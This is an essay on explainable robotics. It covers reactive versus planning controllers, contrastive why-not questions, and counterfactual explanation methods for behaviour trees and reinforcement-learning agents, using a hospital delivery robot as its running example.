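# Whether reactive robots can explain what they did not do, and what would have happened if they had

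## Reactive machines and planning machines

Roboticists have long built programs to control robots in two ways. A reactive program goes straight from sensor readings to a movement, such as turning left when there is an obstacle ahead. A planning program first predicts the results of several movements, then compares them to choose one. Either kind can get a robot down a hallway, but if someone asks about an action the robot did not take, only a planning program might have already evaluated it.

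Suppose a hospital delivery robot can carry medicine from the pharmacy to a ward by a ramp or a corridor. The ramp takes 3 minutes, but the robot has a 10% chance of slipping, which adds 60 minutes. The corridor always takes 8 minutes. The ramp is five minutes faster on nine trips out of ten, but it averages 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 9 minutes, so the robot takes the corridor. A nurse who has been waiting asks why it did not take the ramp.

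Anyone who has those numbers can write a decent answer. The robot's design determines whether it has them or anything that could substitute for them.

### Sense, plan, act

In the older design, the robot follows a fixed cycle of gathering its sensor readings into one model of its surroundings, searching that model for a sequence of actions that should reach the goal, and carrying the sequence out. Shakey, a wheeled robot of the late 1960s, worked roughly like this. *Integrating planning and reactive control* similarly defines AI planning as choosing actions by manipulating explicit descriptions of the world, the goal and what each elementary operation does. For the hospital robot, the description of the ramp would include the chance of a slip.

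For the purposes of explanation, a planner is a machine that chooses an action by predicting the consequences of several candidates and comparing them. Some classical planning programs fit this definition poorly because they stop at the first sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and so compare very little.

In this design, even moderately rich descriptions made the search too slow for realistic use, and the surroundings could change while the robot was still computing. A robot could also execute its finished plan without checking the results. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, argued that a robot that never checks whether its operations have their intended effects is adequate only for simple tasks in carefully engineered settings.

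### Brooks's layers and Kirsh's reply

In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, designed robots without a central model of the world. They had layers of simple behaviours that all ran at once. The lowest layer kept the robot from hitting obstacles, the next made it wander, and one above that made it explore. Each layer consisted of small finite-state machines, which switch among a few internal states in response to simple signals. A higher layer could replace the inputs of a lower one or block its outputs. One such robot, Herbert, fetched soda cans from offices. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, meaning that a robot that can look again has little need of a stored description. "Intelligence without representation" (1991) defends this position at length.

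The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in the same volume of the journal with *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), which gives a fair account of how these machines work before turning to their limits. When something looms in front of the robot, a stop-short module takes control because the designer wired its signal to override the others. In a can-collecting robot, the hand might move as soon as the image stops flowing past and a streak of red appears. To an observer, the robot seems to choose among goals, but the order of precedence is set by the wiring, and no component predicts what any other movement would have brought about.

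It would be too strong to say that such robots have no representations. *Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective that shares Brooks's title, quotes him as remarking that critics often read him as making that claim. Kirsh points out that the robots are full of wires whose signals vary with edges and objects outside, so the dispute is over concepts, which are representations that a machine can recombine and apply to situations that are not actual.

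Kirsh grants the reactive approach a good deal. A jigsaw puzzle is his example of a task that needs no lookahead. Whether a piece fits is visible on the spot, and one correct placement never spoils another. Reacting is enough, he argues, wherever local cues pick out actions with "no irreversibly bad downstream effects". Where they do not, the creature has to represent alternative courses of action to find out which ones end in traps or dead ends. He lists the likely cases:

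- tasks that involve other agents, whose behaviour the creature must predict;
- tasks that depend on things beyond the reach of its senses, such as taking precautions now against a later danger;
- following a recipe or taking advice, which usually comes from nobody's point of view in particular;
- problem solving, such as working out how many sheets of paper will wrap a package;
- creative activity, including much of language.

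His most telling example is a drive home. He drives most of the way automatically, but he has to choose between a boulevard and the highway, and that choice depends on how he thinks each route would turn out. The hospital robot faces the same kind of choice at its junction. A ramp that will cause a slip may look exactly like one that will not, so the camera image does not show the hour's delay that a slip would lead to.

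Kirsh does not prove that reactive machines will fail at such tasks. He has no measurements, and he concedes that nobody can tell whether recall and reasoning are too slow for everyday action without knowing how long they take in a given creature. He does offer speech as a hint that they can be fast, since a speaker picks among dozens of words in a fraction of a second. He also says that where distant considerations matter, a creature must either reason about them or be "pre-tuned to the future". A reactive machine could therefore succeed if someone did the thinking beforehand.

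### Universal plans

In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Marcel Schoppers (1987) had already proposed using a planner to write a robot's reactions in advance. He noted that engineers had so far programmed reactive behaviour only by hand. An ordinary planner starts from one initial state and commits to one course of events. Schoppers gave his planner only the goal, so it had to specify a suitable reaction for every situation it could anticipate. He called the result a universal plan. At run time, the robot senses its situation and performs the reaction listed for it.

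The test problem in Schoppers (1989), *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans*, involves a robot arm, three blocks and a mischievous baby. The arm must build a tower, A on B on C, while the baby knocks towers over, snatches blocks from the gripper and throws them. Predicting what the baby will do next is of little use, but the planner does need to predict the effects of individual actions. It builds the plan from a description of those effects, assuming nothing about the course of future events, and the robot can then act without consulting the description.

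In a bare table of situations and actions, the reasons for an action stay behind with the planner. The hospital robot's table would have a row that reads "at the junction, loaded: corridor", and the 10% and the 60 minutes would be in the planner's files. Schoppers's own format keeps more of the reasons. *Automated plan synthesizer and plan execution method* (Schoppers, 1995), a patent, stores the plan as a tree that links every action to the goal it serves. To get A onto B, the arm must be lowered, and before that B must be clear, the gripper must hold A, and the arm must be over B. The tree therefore contains an answer if someone asks why the arm is clearing B.

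The patent also adds ordering rules, which record that the robot cannot achieve one goal while keeping certain others true. In the tower, B has to go onto C before A goes onto B, because the arm can only grip a block with nothing on top of it. Such a rule comes close to explaining why the robot did not stack A first, since it would have had to unstack A to move B. But the rule records only a conflict between goals that the planner had already found. The tree does not record how long the detour would have taken or how likely it was.

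### The size of the table

Matthew Ginsberg, a Stanford researcher, thought the approach was hopeless for all but small problems. *Universal Planning* (Ginsberg, 1989) defines a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of actions the agent can carry out immediately. If the robot has *n* yes/no sensors and every combination of readings can occur, the plan must cover 2ⁿ situations. With 30 sensors, that is more than a billion.

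A table with a billion rows might still compress into a small circuit, so Ginsberg counts circuits as well. With *a* possible actions, which the robot may perform in any combination, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans. A circuit of *g* two-input gates can take at most 16ᵍ(*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + *a*) forms, because each gate can be one of 16 types, and any of *g* + *n* signals can drive each gate input and each actuator. Each circuit computes only one plan, so *g* has to grow on the order of 2ⁿ for every plan to have a circuit. This is true even if the robot has only one action and the circuit decides only whether to perform it.

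Ginsberg's examples are perhaps more persuasive than the algebra. If the baby keeps moving the first block, a person will try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on many facts, including whose baby it is. Ginsberg accepts preparing for likely contingencies, but argues that an agent cannot precompute its response to everything and so must sometimes stop and think.

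*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman, 1989) objects that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, while real tasks have structure that allows smaller circuits. The counting argument would also make vision impossible, since vision would need circuitry exponential in the number of pixels. Ginsberg had offered stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" as a task beyond universal plans. In a day, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program with a central circuit of 152 gates that copies any stack it is shown. He demonstrated it on 45 blocks, which can stand in about 10⁵⁶ configurations.

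Blockhead's 152 gates depend on a visual system that can find a block with a given letter and keep a few markers on the scene, and Chapman admits that he let this system read the simulated blocks directly. Blockhead is still a counterexample to the idea that a large space of situations needs a large controller. It also has memory, in the positions of its markers, and Chapman objected to the word "reactive" for its more elaborate relative, Pengi. But memory alone does not make Blockhead a planner, because it never compares where two actions would lead.

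Schoppers's own defence of universal plans, *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), was more modest. It presents them as stored reactions, which take more memory but allow a faster response. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg accepted a distinction between plans that cover all situations and plans that only store some results of earlier planning.

Jonsson and Backstrom (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved that universal plans cannot in general be small, fast and sure to reach every reachable goal all at once, unless a standard conjecture of complexity theory is false. Here "small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Dropping either the size or the speed requirement makes the construction easy. If the plan can be large, an enormous decision tree will do, and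 if it can be slow, the robot can run a complete planner at every step, perform the first action of the shortest plan and discard the rest.

That last machine is an awkward case for the definition. It maps situations to actions, so it counts as a universal plan, but it chooses each action by planning. An observer who records only situations and actions cannot tell it from a table. One has to know how a machine computes its choice to know which questions about the ramp it could answer.

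### Hybrid designs

Most engineers wanted to combine planning with reaction. From the late 1980s several groups built robots in layers of a different kind, with a slow planner on top, fast reactive skills at the bottom and usually a sequencing program in between. The planner might produce "leave the room, follow the hall to the left, take the third door on the right", and the skills would steer the robot around a chair in the way. Ginsberg discusses a proposal by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson that gets a similar effect by letting the table contain the entry "plan". Chapman thought that hybrids combined the worst of both approaches, because planning required too much computation and reactive systems looked too little ahead for either to make up for the other's weakness. The design nevertheless became common.

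What a hybrid robot can explain depends on which layer made the choice. If the hospital robot's planner chose the corridor, it may have compared the two routes. If the robot then swerved left around a trolley, the skill that steered it probably never evaluated a swerve to the right.

### What a learning machine may hold

Brooks wrote his robots' rules himself, while Schoppers had a program derive them. Many later robots learn from data instead, and three kinds of learned object matter for explanation.

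A policy is the rule that turns a robot's observations, and its goal if it has one, into an action. Every robot that acts has a policy in this sense, even one that runs a planner at every step. A reactive policy produces the action directly, without predicting and comparing the outcomes of different actions.

An action value, or Q-value, is one number that estimates the total future reward from taking an action in a given situation, given how the machine will behave afterwards. If the machine loses one point for every minute of delivery time, the correct values at the junction are −9 for the ramp and −8 for the corridor.

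A world model predicts what happens next, given the present situation and an action. For the ramp, it would predict arrival after 3 minutes with probability 0.9 and after 63 minutes with probability 0.1. The −9 follows from this forecast, but it would also follow from many others.

How engineers train a machine largely determines which of these it has. In its basic form, behaviour cloning produces only a policy, trained to reproduce the actions recorded in demonstrations. If the hospital logs a year of porters pushing trolleys down the corridor and trains the robot on the logs, the robot will learn to take the corridor. The porters may have avoided the ramp because trolleys slip on it, or because the corridor passes the coffee machine, and the training data could be identical in both cases.

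Model-free reinforcement learning adjusts a machine according to the rewards that follow the actions it tries. Some methods learn action values and choose the action with the highest value, others train a policy directly, and many combine the two. None of them is designed to build a world model.

Model-based learning aims to build a predictive model, but the machine may not use it when it acts. Some systems are planners because they consult the model at every decision. Others use the model only as a simulator for training a policy, then run the policy without it. These systems resemble Schoppers's robot, which can move without the predictions that shaped its reactions.

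Vision-language-action models are neural networks that take camera images and an instruction and output robot or vehicle movements. They usually belong with the cloned policies because most learn largely from recorded demonstrations. Some also produce text, and some newer designs forecast future images, so the label alone does not show what a given system contains. The training method is not conclusive either, since researchers have found signs of planning inside some agents that were not given a world model.

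## What someone asks when they ask why a robot did not act

Before anyone can explain why a robot did not act, they have to know which action the question is about. While the hospital robot rolls down the corridor, it is not taking the ramp, calling the lift, watering the plants in the lobby or going back to the pharmacy. A log of its movements would contain the trip down the corridor but none of these non-actions.

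Philosophers who write about omissions have the same difficulty. In *The Metaphysics of Omissions*, Bernstein uses "omission" for any action or event that does not occur. She notes that her typing is also a failure to score a football goal, cook a nine-course meal and fix a broken iPhone. One view she surveys holds that an omission is just whatever the agent did instead, described negatively. The robot's failure to take the ramp would then be its trip down the corridor. This view avoids mysterious negative events but does little to explain omissions. The same trip is also a failure to call the lift, and the two failures may need different explanations. The ramp is slippery, while the robot may have no way to press the lift's button.

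Causation raises a similar problem. Suppose a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. The plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it, but it would also have lived if the Queen of England had, and nobody names her as a cause. Some philosophers reply that context determines which omission is relevant, and others that a norm does, such as the gardener's promise. Bernstein proposes that an omitted event matters more the closer it came to happening. Henne, Pinillos and De Brigard (2016) defend the appeal to norms with experimental evidence in *Cause by Omission and Norm*. The nurse's question fits this view, because she expects a delivery robot to take the quickest route, not to water plants.

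### The contrast in the question

Many philosophers and psychologists hold that every why-question contains a contrast. Miller (2017) surveys their work in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?". P is the fact, which happened, and Q is the foil, which did not. The foil is often what the person asking expected.

Whether an answer is good depends on the foil. Suppose Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. Being hot explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she did not turn on the air conditioning, since it was a reason to do that too. Similarly, "the ward needed its medicine" explains a trip by either route, so the nurse needs to be told about a difference between the routes, such as the risk of slipping on the ramp.

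Miller's later paper, *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), builds this requirement into formal causal models. Miller argues that a complete explanation of the fact and another of the foil do not together answer the question. The paper also distinguishes "rather than" questions from "but" questions, such as "Why did the robot take the corridor today, but the ramp yesterday?" This "but" question compares two trips that both happened, so the answer should cite a difference between them.

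People often leave the foil unstated. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions for the robots. Of the 190 why-questions, 33 named an alternative action and 21 named an extra task that the robot had not done. One person asked why the robot threw away the milk without asking first. The scenarios included few failures, so these counts may understate how often people ask such questions when a robot fails.

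Some philosophers deny that every why-question has a hidden foil. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. This objection matters less here, because the foil is explicit in "Why didn't you take the ramp?"

A robot that volunteers explanations has a harder job, since it must detect for itself that it has not acted. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that explains actions likely to surprise its user. The robot explains an action when that action follows a step it has not followed before. Only an action can trigger this rule, so a robot that stopped at the junction would offer no explanation.

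### Five ways of not taking the ramp

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright wrote about forbearance, which is narrower than omission. In *Act and Ability*, a chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), he says that an agent forbears to do something, in the weakest sense, if it can do the thing on that occasion and does not. By this definition, a person cannot forbear to change the weather, or to close a window that is already closed. In a stronger sense, the agent also knows that it can do the thing, and in a still stronger sense, it decides not to.

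Von Wright also distinguishes two senses of "can". An agent has an ability if it knows how to do something and usually succeeds when it tries. It may still be unable to do it on a particular occasion because something gets in the way. If a porter parks a bed across the ramp, the robot cannot climb this ramp now, but it keeps its ability to climb ramps. It would lose that ability if the porter removed one of its wheels.

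With these distinctions, at least five different situations could lie behind the robot's failure to take the ramp:

- The ramp is not in its repertoire. The robot has no routine for climbing, or no ramp on its map.
- A rule forbids it. The hospital may have banned robots from the ramp during visiting hours.
- Something blocks it, such as the parked bed.
- The robot never considered it. It could have climbed the ramp, but nothing in its software evaluated doing so.
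- The robot considered the ramp and rejected it. Its planner predicted a longer average trip that way.

The nurse sees the same thing every time, but the right response varies. She could move a bed herself, but she would have to ask someone else to change a rule or install a climbing routine. Only the last case is forbearance in the sense that involves deciding. A robot that never considered the ramp forbears only in the weakest sense, as is true of many of a reactive robot's non-actions. Machines that choose by action values fall in between, because they score the ramp without predicting the trip.

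Observers often guess wrongly why a robot did not act. In the experiment behind *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup because the cup was slightly out of reach, which they did not know. In some versions the robot shook its head and did not move its arm, and participants then wanted to know why it had disobeyed. They wanted an explanation in every version, even when the robot's movements hinted at the problem.

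### A robot that checks its commands

Some robots can identify the case themselves. Thielstrom, Roque and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Explanations of Action Failures in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, describe a robot that works from a database of action scripts and runs a series of checks when someone gives it a command:

1. It looks for a script for every action that the command requires. If one is missing, it reports an ignorance failure.
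2. It checks whether the speaker has the authority to give the command. If not, it reports an obligation failure.
3. It checks the conditions listed at the start of the script, for example that nothing stands in its way. If one is false, it reports a condition failure.
4. It carries out the script. If a step does not return the expected result, it reports an execution failure.

The robot then puts the failure into a sentence template. If someone tells it to prepare a product while the scale is occupied, the robot can use the fullest template to say that preparing a product requires weighing it, and that the robot cannot weigh it because the scale is occupied. With the shortest template, the robot says only that it cannot weigh the product.

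Thielstrom and colleagues showed 100 people videos of the robot failing and asked them to pick the right remedy from five options. People who heard the shortest explanation template picked correctly less often than those who heard any other. The study measured whether listeners understood the explanations. The explanations are true of the robot by design, because the check that stops the action also supplies the reason.

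These checks cover an action that is missing from the robot's repertoire, one that it may not perform for this speaker, and one that something blocks. They start only when someone commands an action, so they do not cover actions the robot never considered. If nobody had ordered the hospital robot up the ramp, a system like this would have nothing to report about it. The checks also do not cover actions the robot considered and rejected, because it tests only whether it can and should obey and never predicts that another action would turn out better.

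### Four questions about the ramp

Even when the robot could have taken the ramp, the nurse's "Why didn't it?" can mean at least four things.

| Type of answer | What the nurse wants to know | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input counterfactual | What would have had to be different for the robot to take the ramp? | If it had been carrying nothing, it would have taken the ramp. |
| Consequence prediction | What happens if it takes the ramp? | It arrives after 3 minutes nine times out of ten and after 63 minutes otherwise, which averages 9. |
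| Hindsight counterfactual | What would have happened on the ramp this morning? | The ramp was dry and the robot would not have slipped, so the medicine would have come five minutes sooner. |
| Reason explanation | What made it choose the corridor? | Its planner predicted a shorter average time by the corridor, and it picks the route with the shortest average. |

All of these answers could be true of the same trip. The ramp can be the worse choice on average and still have been faster on one dry morning. A nurse who hears only the forecast may think the robot saved time today, while a nurse who hears only about this morning may think it chose badly.

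An input counterfactual can be exact and still leave out the consequences of the action not taken. In an example from *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), a robot ends a memory exercise after a wrong answer, and a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and the robot would have repeated the sequence if it had been 0.7 or lower. The caregiver learns the threshold, but not whether a repetition would have upset the user.

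The questions also differ in what someone has to know to answer them. An engineer with good records of the ramp could forecast its delays without seeing the robot's software. To reconstruct this morning's trip, the engineer would also need evidence about the conditions at the time. Answering an input counterfactual requires enough access to the policy to at least run it on other inputs. Even that may not be enough for a reason explanation, since a planner and a table can make the same choice in every situation.

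Participants in the study by Wachowiak and colleagues gave their highest importance ratings to questions about potential problems, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing. These questions averaged about 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for why-questions. If the person wants to know what the robot would do next, an engineer could answer by running its policy on that situation, even if the policy is purely reactive.

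### Whether robots have reasons

The last row of the table assumes that a robot's choice can have a reason, which some philosophers doubt. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, separates the reasons why something happens from the reasons for which someone acts. If he misses a lecture because he overslept, oversleeping explains his absence, but it was not his reason for staying away. If he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, he is acting for that reason.

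There are always explanatory reasons for what a robot does. Sandis calls its programming the structuring cause and its surroundings the triggering cause. For a robot that selects its actions from a table, the row "at the junction, loaded: corridor" is the structuring cause, and arriving at the junction with a load is the triggering cause. The open question for Sandis is whether a robot can act in light of considerations that it takes to favour an action. The risk of slipping may be one of the designer's reasons for writing the row, even if nothing in the robot represents slipping.

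Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system's behaviour can be explained by its reasons. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and that black-box models do not meet this condition. It concludes that causal explanations suit them better, and that talk of reasons could lead users to rely on the models too much. *How Are Robots’ Reasons for Action Grounded?* allows that robots without consciousness have reasons, but grounds those reasons in the conscious experience of their programmers or users. By contrast, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, argues that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well.

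Much of this dispute concerns what it takes to have a reason in the full sense, but the nurse is asking a narrower question. She wants to know whether a prediction about the ramp caused the robot to take the corridor, and an engineer can investigate that without settling whether the robot cares about delays. In this weaker sense, a planner that compared 9 minutes with 8 has a reason explanation for its choice. That explanation does not apply to a robot that copied the porters, even if the numbers are accurate.

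Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021), in *Explaining in Time*, argue that social robots should give only explanations that accurately represent how they operate. They compare a robot's design to a flagpole. An observer can calculate the pole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not make the pole that tall. Similarly, a pattern that predicts a robot's behaviour may not be what produces it. They also object to a robot claiming it was "just trying to help" if nothing in its design corresponds to helping.

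Their own example is a simulated shopping robot with explicit, ranked rules. It should leave with as many items as possible, but a higher-priority rule forbids leaving with anything it has not bought. It has enough money for a watch or a pair of glasses, but not both. If its owner asks why it did not bring both, the rule against shoplifting is a true answer, because the robot uses that rule to choose its actions. The standard is much harder to meet for a learned policy that contains no such rules.

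People want more from explanations than accuracy. Miller distinguishes an explanation from a justification, which shows that a decision was good but does not necessarily describe how the system reached it. He also suggests that a less likely but more persuasive explanation might sometimes be better if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way.

Suppose the hospital robot learned its route from porters who liked to pass the coffee machine, but someone tells the nurse that it avoided the ramp because of the risk of slipping. The slip figures are correct and justify the choice. But she may now expect the robot to avoid a freshly mopped corridor too, and nothing in its training supports that expectation.

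## Finding the change in input that would have changed the action

A purely reactive policy contains no forecast of the ramp, but an engineer can run it as often as they like. They can feed it this morning's sensor readings again, change one, and see whether the output switches from "corridor" to "ramp". The smallest change that switches the output gives an input counterfactual.

In symbols, let π be the policy, x the recorded input and a′ the action the nurse expected. The engineer looks for an altered input x′ that solves this problem:

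minimise d(x, x′) subject to π(x′) = a′

Here d measures how far apart two inputs are. Suppose the hospital robot has a sensor that rates the ramp's wetness from 0 to 1, and it takes the corridor if the reading exceeds 0.4 and the ramp otherwise. This morning the reading was 0.55. The distance to a changed reading w′ is |w′ − 0.55|, and the robot takes the ramp only if w′ ≤ 0.4, so the solution is w′ = 0.4, a change of 0.15. The engineer can tell the nurse that the robot would have taken the ramp if the reading had been 0.4 or lower.

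The engineer can find this out by running the policy, without reading the rule. The policy outputs "corridor" at 0.55, and a trial run at 0 gives "ramp". A run at the midpoint, 0.275, also gives "ramp", so they try 0.4125 next, which gives "corridor". After ten halvings, they know the threshold to within about 0.0005. This method relies on the policy having only one threshold. A learned policy might also switch to the ramp between 0.50 and 0.52, and halving could miss that band even though it is nearer to 0.55.

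With more than one input, the nearest change that would have altered the action depends on how distance is measured as well as on the policy. Suppose the robot takes the corridor only if the ramp is wet and its tray is loaded. Either a drier ramp or an empty tray would have sent it up the ramp. If emptying the tray counts as a change of 1, the drier ramp is nearer, at 0.15. If it counts as 0.1, the empty tray is nearer. The policy doesn't determine this, so whoever writes the search has to decide which changes count as small.

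### A robot in an entrance hall

In *What Would I Do If...?*, Love, Andriella and Alenyà ran this kind of search on a real robot that stood in the entrance hall of a university building and tried to get people to talk to it. To get a score for each person in view, the robot multiplies its confidence that it has detected their pose correctly by an engagement value, which depends on how far away they are and whether they are looking at it. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the robot waves at that person. Otherwise it greets nobody in particular.

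To explain a choice, the program tries different values of each variable and looks for a point beyond which the robot would always have decided differently. For example, it might find that the robot would not have waved at Person A if they had been three metres or more away.

The researchers then tested whether such explanations help. Ninety-two people read about a choice the robot had just made and predicted what it would do in a similar scene with one more person in it. The control group read only what the robot had done. A second group also read the reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot. A third group read the reason and a counterfactual, such as that the robot would have tried Person B if Person A had been looking away. A correct prediction earned 1 point, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" 0.

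The control group averaged 0.06, the group with reasons 0.23 and the group with counterfactuals 0.03. Reasons helped people, and adding the counterfactual cancelled the benefit. Each person answered only one question, and the averages differ by about a fifth of the typical spread between individuals, so this is fairly weak evidence against counterfactual sentences. Love and colleagues suggest that the longer text may have been too much to take in. People may also have read a preference into it, as if the robot had wanted to talk to Person B and settled for Person A.

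### Searching a behaviour tree

Many reactive robots use rules more complex than a single threshold. A common format is the behaviour tree, in which the control program regularly sends a signal, called a tick, down from the top of the tree. Each leaf either checks a condition or performs an action, and every node that receives the tick returns a status of success, failure or running. A sequence node tries its children from left to right until one does not succeed, while a fallback node tries them in the same order until one does not fail.

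The wetness rule makes a small tree:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Check that the wetness reading is 0.4 or lower
    - Take the ramp
  - Take the corridor

At a reading of 0.55, the check fails, so the sequence fails before it reaches the ramp action, and the fallback node moves on to the corridor.

An engineer can read the answer off a tree this small, but a nurse may not be able to, and real trees are much larger. Earlier programs could answer "Why are you doing this?" by naming a node higher up, but their designers did not build them to explain actions that the robot had not taken. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, by the researchers who ran the entrance-hall study, fills this gap by turning the tree into a causal model, in which each variable has a rule that computes it from the variables that affect it. The program builds the model as follows:

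1. It creates variables for each node of the tree: whether the node ran, what it reported and, for an action node, which action it chose.
2. It links these variables according to the rules of the tree. The ramp action runs only if the check before it succeeded, and the corridor action runs only if the whole sequence failed.
3. It adds knowledge that an engineer supplies about which readings each leaf uses or changes, and how the readings affect one another. For the hospital robot, this might include the fact that rain makes the ramp wet. Each reading gets a new copy whenever an action could have changed it, so the model never runs in a circle.

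A question has the form why(A, B), where A is the fact and B the foil. The nurse's question becomes why(the ramp action did not run, the ramp action ran). To answer it, the program does the following:

1. It restores the values that the robot logged at the time.
2. It discards every variable that could not have affected the one in question.
3. It forces one remaining variable to a different value, ignoring whatever normally sets it, and recomputes everything that depends on it.
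4. If the foil comes true, it records the change as an explanation. If no single change works, it tries changing two variables together, then three, up to a limit.

The hospital robot would have run the ramp action if the wetness check had succeeded, or if the wetness reading had been 0.4. If it was raining, and dry weather would have kept the reading below the threshold, the program also gives the rain as an explanation. A program that changed each reading separately would miss the rain, because the policy never uses it directly. If the nurse then asks why the reading was 0.55, the program can search back through earlier ticks.

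In this search, the smallest change is the one that alters the fewest variables, however far it moves them. The program also has to divide continuous readings into steps. If it tried only 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on, it would report to the nurse that the robot would have taken the ramp at 0.25, which is true but suggests the wrong threshold.

The researchers tested the program on 450 combinations of random trees and random sets of yes/no variables. They ran each tree from a default starting state, then again with one variable flipped. In 1,113 of the 1,800 comparisons, the tree behaved as before, so there was nothing to explain. In the other 687, they asked the program why the behaviour had differed, and its list of explanations always included the flipped variable. The program took about 0.03 seconds on average and never more than 0.4 seconds.

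A perfect score is not very surprising, because flipping the variable back restores the original behaviour, so a program that tries every single change in a correct causal model has to find it. The test mainly confirms that the program builds the model correctly when given the right background knowledge. If the hospital's engineers forget to record that rain makes the ramp wet, the program cannot give rain as an explanation. The lists of explanations can also be long. An earlier version of the paper reports an average of about three explanations per question and a maximum of 27.

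### Generated pictures

A neural policy that works from camera images takes thousands of pixels as input, with no variable called "wetness" for the engineer to alter. Changing as few pixels as possible is not much use, because a neural network may switch to another action after changes that nobody can see. The altered image therefore also has to look like something the camera could have recorded.

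This is hard enough that few people have tried it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts only five methods that explain an agent's action by producing an altered situation. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed one for agents that play Atari video games. They split the agent's trained network in two. The first part compresses the image into 256 numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a probability for each action. They then train several more networks on frames from the agent's own play:

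- An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then restores it, reduces the agent's 256 numbers to 128. Its training encourages nearby points to correspond to realistic internal states.
- An encoder reduces the game image to 16 numbers, while a rival network tries to work out the agent's action probabilities from them. The encoder learns to defeat its rival, so the 16 numbers describe the scene but leave out whatever determined the action.
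- A generator redraws the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities.

To make a counterfactual image, the program starts from the point z₀ that represents the agent's actual internal state. It then moves in small steps towards a point z that minimises this sum:

‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′ | z))

The first term keeps z near the starting point, and the second falls as the probability of the foil a′ rises. The generator then redraws the scene with the new action probabilities. This is the same kind of search as for the wetness threshold, but it measures distance inside the networks and needs the generator to turn the result into a picture.

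Some of the pictures are informative. One from the game Q\*bert, where a character hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its squares, shows that the agent would have hopped up and to the left if it had already visited the square to its upper right. Others show impossible game states. One from Seaquest has the player's submarine in two places at once, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points to a Pacman picture in which the agent is supposed to move left but Ms Pacman is missing.

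The pictures nevertheless helped people find a fault. Olson and colleagues trained two agents to play Space Invaders about equally well, but hid the player's ship from one of them. After watching videos of both, 17 of 30 people picked the flawed agent. After studying the generated pictures, 27 did. Nobody worked out what the flaw was from the videos, but 60% did from the pictures.

Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each situation, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently. The number of people who picked the flawed agent fell from 19 to 14, though the drop could be due to chance. The closest real frame often differed from the original in many ways at once, so people could not tell which difference mattered.

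### Whether the pictures change the action

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) takes a simpler approach. It sorts the agent's game frames into groups according to the action the agent chose, then trains an image-translation network to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another, as similar networks turn photographs of horses into zebras. The training rewards the network for producing frames that look real and seem to belong to the target group. The network must also translate each frame back into the original, which discourages irrelevant changes. The method uses the agent's choices but doesn't require access to its internal numbers.

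In one example, Pacman turns left instead of taking the shortest path to a pill. In the generated picture, a nearby ghost is missing and the agent goes right, towards the pill. The detour therefore seems to depend on the ghost, although the picture does not show whether anything in the agent predicted a collision.

Huber and colleagues also fed the generated pictures back to the agents to check whether they chose the other action. They did so for 46% to 70% of the new pictures, depending on the agent, and for only 17% to 28% of those made by the older method. The remaining pictures were not counterfactuals, because they did not lead the agent to choose the other action. A developer could run the policy on every picture and discard the failures, as the behaviour-tree program does with changes that do not produce the foil.

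The older method did especially badly on the two Space Invaders agents, changing the action only 17% or 18% of the time. Yet people had used it to find the hidden-ship flaw. Huber and colleagues explain that the method is good at leaving irrelevant objects alone. In the pictures for the flawed agent, the ship never moved, and people could notice that even if the agent would not have acted as the caption claimed.

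Huber and colleagues also tested whether people understood an agent's strategy, which is harder. They trained three Pacman agents, rewarding one mostly for eating blue ghosts, one for eating power pills and one for staying alive. Participants saw five frames from each agent and had to name the objects most important to its strategy. People who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 out of 3 points, those who saw pictures from the older method averaged 1.18, and those who saw pictures from the new method averaged 1.65.

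This better understanding did not help participants choose which agent would score more points or survive longer. That choice also requires knowing how well each strategy works in Pacman, which the pictures do not show. Participants were also no more satisfied with the pictures than with plain frames, perhaps because many pictures had visible flaws.

### Situations out of reach

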